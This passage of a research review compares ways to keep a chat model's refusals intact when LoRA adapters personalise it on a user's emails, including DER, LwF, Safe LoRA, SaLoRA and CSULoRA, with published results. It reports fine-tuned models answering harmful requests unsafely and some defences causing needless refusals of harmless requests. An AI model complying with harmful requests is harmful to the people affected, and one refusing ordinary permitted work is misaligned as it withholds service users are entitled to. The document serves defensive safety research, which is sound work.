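In the same experiment, doubling the rank of the ordinary LoRA adapters from 16 to 32 raised the unsafe share in Llama-2-7B-Chat but lowered it in the other three models.

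SaLoRA suits private personal data well because a provider can supply the harmful requests and the user's device can calculate the starting weights from local records. The extra preparation took about 7 minutes, compared with roughly 3 hours of training on a server processor, and the saved adapter was twice as large.

The bigger uncertainty is whether an adapter trained with SaLoRA can still learn a person's style. SaLoRA blocks the 32 strongest directions in the model's output on harmful requests, and some of them are probably active for any text. Blocking them could prevent the adapter from learning how Ruth opens her emails. At rank 16, commonsense accuracy was slightly higher with SaLoRA than with LoRA (62.9% against 59.2%), but accuracy on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how well a model can imitate a person.

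### Treating refusals as an earlier task

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing earlier skills. In *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues used six of its methods to try to preserve refusals. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, then trained rank-8 adapters on school maths, film-review sentiment or programming. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely after this harmless training, and its score on maths problems.

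| Method | How it protects refusals | Unsafe, maths | Unsafe, reviews | Unsafe, code | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| DER | Keeps the model's predictions on stored refusals | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays refusals, with a brief unlearning step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored refusals | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
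| LwF | Keeps internal states on the user's data close to the original | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| MagMax | Merges the safety and task changes, keeping the larger for each weight | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |

DER (Dark Experience Replay) had the best overall balance in the study. It minimises

loss on the user's data + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

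where the average runs over stored harmful requests with refusals. Here f(x) is the current model's raw score for every possible next token, and z is the score that the aligned model gave before training. Matching all the scores preserves more of the original behaviour than training on the words of the refusal alone.

LwF (Learning without Forgetting) needs no stored refusals. It minimises

loss on the user's data + β × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

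where h and h₀ are the last hidden states of the current and original models, and x comes from the user's own data. This is convenient for privacy but awkward for style, since it holds the model back on exactly the emails it should learn to imitate. In Mistral-7B, LwF cut the maths score from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER kept it at 48.2%.

DER leaves the model freer to learn from emails because its penalty applies only to harmful requests. It also needs few stored refusals. In a test where 10% of the maths data was harmful, using 50 stored refusals instead of 250 raised unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But in the same setting, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary training.

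Storing the original scores could take up too much space on a phone. Fifty refusals of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, produce 640 million scores, or about 1.3 GB at two bytes each. The phone could instead recalculate the scores by switching the adapter off. But if a provider has already merged a task adapter into the model, the scores should come from the original chat model, because otherwise DER would preserve any damage from the task training.

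The size of the improvement may not carry over to commercial chat models. Training on ordinary maths data ruined refusals in Alssum and colleagues' model, but Cao and colleagues saw almost no loss in most of their models after maths training. Refusals learned in a short round of supervised training may be unusually easy to lose, and perhaps easier to preserve. Alssum and colleagues also didn't test an instruction-style dataset like Alpaca.

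*SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that existing defences, including Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, address a single round of training, so small losses in safety could add up over repeated updates. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies replaying safety examples while a model is trained on three tasks in each of the six possible orders, which is closer to how an assistant would change over time. A simpler option for the owner of a per-user adapter is to train a new one from the aligned model at each update instead of continuing the old one, so the losses cannot accumulate in the weights. This takes longer, but it also removes the influence of deleted emails.

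### Correcting a finished adapter

Other methods alter an adapter after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compare the chat model with the base model it came from. For each adapted weight matrix, they calculate

V = W_aligned − W_base

and treat the result as a record of what alignment changed. If ΔW = BA is the adapter's change to the same matrix, the corrected version is CΔW, with

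C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The method makes this replacement only where the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold. The low similarity suggests that the adapter has moved away from the directions of alignment.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca, Safe LoRA reduced the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase from 86.7% to 6.7%. The 86.7% figure exaggerates the danger, since those answers had an average harm score of only 2.25 out of 5. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, Safe LoRA lowered the rate from 9.7% to 3.9% with no loss of summary quality. Neither dataset had done much damage to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so Safe LoRA had little to correct.

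Safe LoRA needs no user data and no further training, but someone has to choose the threshold, which requires testing refusals. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for the Llama-2 summaries, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 0.85 to 0.95, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. *Dialectics of Alignment* also found that the method needs a strongly aligned chat model. With the settings in *SaLoRA*, Safe LoRA reduced unsafe answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 23.7% to 15.7%.

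Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, avoid the threshold by shrinking parts of the adapter gradually. They find the main input and output directions of V, then split ΔW into four parts according to whether each side lies within those directions. The part that lies within them on both sides, ΔW_in, stays unchanged. The corrected adapter is

ΔW_in + Σ ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

where the sum covers the other three parts and

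λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05 × E_total)

E is the squared size of a part. This is the closest matrix to the original adapter when the method penalises each of those three parts by λ_b. Suppose the part inside has a squared size of 4 and the other three have squared sizes of 1, 1 and 14. The denominator is 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5, so the largest part has λ = 14/5 = 2.8 and shrinks to 1/(1 + 2.8), or 26%, of its original size. The two small parts keep 83% of theirs. A final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

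The researchers trained two models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered without a recognised refusal phrase, and their scores for following detailed instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, not refused | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction score | Gemma-3-4B, not refused | Gemma-3-4B, instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
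| Before training | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. It kept about 60% of the improvement in following instructions in Llama and all of it in Gemma. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods because they ran on default settings and SaLoRA had only 64 safety examples. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues mixed in harmful data because harmless training had weakened refusals inconsistently in their preliminary work, so the study doesn't show how CSULoRA affects an adapter trained only on harmless data.

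Both corrections should run on the owner's device, because an adapter may contain memorised facts and sending it to a provider would expose them. The device would need the weights of both the base model and the chat model, or a file of directions that the provider had calculated from them.

### Whether safety has its own directions

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA use V to identify the directions that matter for safety, but V contains everything that changed between the base model and the chat model, including the ability to follow instructions and the assistant's polite voice. The methods also don't account for which way an adapter moves along those directions. An adapter that subtracted the strongest direction of V would undo part of the alignment, but both methods would leave it unchanged because it lies entirely inside the protected space.

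Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model separately on maths and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay along the strongest directions of V. Keeping the part along these directions, rather than along random ones, made the maths training more effective and the harmful training more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

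The researchers then trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along V's strongest directions. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but lowered maths accuracy less. The changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from useful training than with alignment.

This suggests that the corrections may instead work simply by weakening the adapter. Safe LoRA's C is not a true projection, because doubling V also doubles CΔW, so it can shrink an adapter as well as redirect it. CSULoRA shrinks three of the four parts by design. A useful control would multiply the whole adapter by a constant such as 0.5 and compare refusals at the same level of skill. If that worked equally well, the owner of an email assistant would not need V.

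*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* provides some evidence that a provider could add safety as a separate LoRA adapter with little effect on a model's other abilities. When researchers trained safety this way, the adapter's directions were almost unrelated to the main directions of the model's existing weights, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But they compared the adapter with the existing weights, not with what a later user might teach the model, so the result doesn't show that the adapter would keep its full effect after training on personal data.

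Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge the objection and call their safety directions only a proxy. Their results still suggest that the method can be useful without a clean separation, at least when the training data includes harmful examples. The risk for a personal adapter is that the method shrinks the parts that carry the owner's style.

### Keeping the records out of the weights

A developer can also leave the aligned model unchanged and have the assistant look up relevant emails when it writes. The model then keeps its trained refusals, and deleting an email from the store removes it completely. The assistant can use new emails without retraining, and the method works with a very small archive.

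Retrieval doesn't fully protect refusals, since harmless stored memories made several assistants comply with harmful requests more often. It also imitates everyday style less well than fine-tuning. Including sample emails in the prompt can help, but 20 emails of 100 tokens each add 2,000 tokens to every request. Qi and colleagues note that people often prefer fine-tuning because it avoids these extra tokens and tends to give better and more stable results.

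The eight-number user codes of Sui and colleagues are a compromise. They require storing much less personal information than a full adapter does, though the user's history still needs protection. They still change the model's behaviour, but a provider could test many possible codes for lost refusals before a new user joins and without reading that person's records.

An application can also use the adapter only where it is needed. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends that applications allow a fallback to the model without personalisation. An email assistant could go further by sending each request to the aligned model first and switching on the adapter only if that model does not refuse. This would preserve the style and most refusals, but the owner would also get the aligned model's needless refusals. It would not stop the adapter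 from adding Tom's diagnosis to a harmless note. The method is simple enough to test, but no one seems to have measured how well it works for personal adapters.

### Reminders and output filters

The easiest remedy to apply is a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly. In the *SaLoRA* experiments, one such reminder, Self-Reminder, reduced unsafe answers after LoRA training on Alpaca from 23.7% to 11.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 11.7% to 10.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. InferAligner, which adjusts the model's internal states as it answers, reduced them to 13.5% and 6.7% in the same two models. Combining the reminder with SaLoRA worked much better, reducing them to 1.4% and 0.0%, so a reminder is better used with a stronger remedy than alone.

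An output filter doesn't depend on the adapter's refusals, so it keeps working however often the owner retrains, and it doesn't change the style of permitted emails. Running it on the provider's server would let the provider read the drafts, while running it on a phone takes memory. Llama Guard 3, the classifier used for several of these safety scores, has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the assistant in the iPhone study.

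Filters also make mistakes on unfamiliar writing. A filter trained on chatbot answers might misjudge Ruth's terse emails, and blocking a harmless message to Marek would be a nuisance. Filters would also be unreliable at detecting privacy failures such as the note about Tom.
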